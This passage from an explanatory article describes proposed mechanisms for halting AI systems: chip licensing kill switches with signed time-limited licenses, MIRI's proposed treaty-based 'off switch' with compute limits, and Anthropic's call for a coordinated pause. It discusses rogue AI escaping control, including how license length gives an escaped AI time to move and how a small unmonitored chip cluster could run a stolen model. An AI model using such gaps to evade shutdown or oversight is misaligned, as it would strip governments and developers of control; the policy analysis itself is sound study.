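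In a typical design, the authority signs a license with a key that only it holds. The license names a chip and sets how long it may run. A protected part of the chip checks the signature and starts a timer, and the chip stops or slows down if the timer runs out before a new license arrives. Blocking the network to protect the AI would therefore shut it down, because new licenses couldn't reach the chip.

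The length of the license involves a trade-off. If licenses last one minute, an AI loses its chips within a minute of a refusal, but so does everyone else if the licensing service fails for longer than that. Renewing 20 million chips every minute would also mean sending

20,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 333,000 licenses per second.

Computers can sign that many licenses, but the service would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Two-week licenses would outlast almost any outage, but they would also give a rogue AI up to two weeks to move. Short licenses make more sense for a test site than for a hospital's servers.

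The authority also needs to know which chips to refuse a license. Officials cannot tell from a license what a chip is running, so if they had traced an AI only to a cloud company, they might have to cut off many innocent customers.

CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of this technology would need much stronger protection against tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. Adding it to new chips would not change the millions already in use. Foreign buyers may also see it as a weapon. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued that a kill switch would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. Several countries could share control of the signing key, which would make it harder to abuse but also harder to refuse a license quickly.

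### An off switch for AI development

Barnett, Scher and other MIRI researchers use "off switch" to mean the monitoring, laws and treaties that would let governments halt dangerous AI development around the world whenever they decide to. Governments could build this without agreeing that a halt is necessary now. The researchers want governments to start early because inspectors, chip registers and treaties would take years to prepare, and an AI might become uncontrollable before they were ready.

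The first step is to find existing chips and record new ones as they leave the factory. Owners then move large groups of chips into registered data centers, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. National laws let officials stop a forbidden project, and a treaty commits countries to do the same and to check on each other. If a member cheats or a country stays outside the treaty, the others need some way to respond, such as the proposed sanctions, sabotage or airstrikes.

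A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 gives some numbers. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, while the largest runs of that year used several hundred times as many. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. A hidden group of 16 would therefore need

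10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 156 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. By then, inspectors would have had many chances to find it.

Better training methods would weaken the limit. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a permitted training run would produce a model that had once needed nine times as much computing. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. Research would be much harder to police than data centers, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers and share the results in a short message. The restrictions would also give governments considerable power over what scientists may study and publish.

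In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of the AI developer Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work. Quartz (2026) reports that they worried about AI systems designing their own successors. A temporary pause among leading developers would be far simpler to carry out than MIRI's proposed worldwide halt, but each company would still want proof that its rivals had stopped.

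MIRI's off switch would do more to prevent a dangerous AI from being built than to stop one that had already escaped. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model and run dozens of agents. A group of chips that small would escape monitoring under the draft, and though it couldn't train such a model, it could run a stolen copy.
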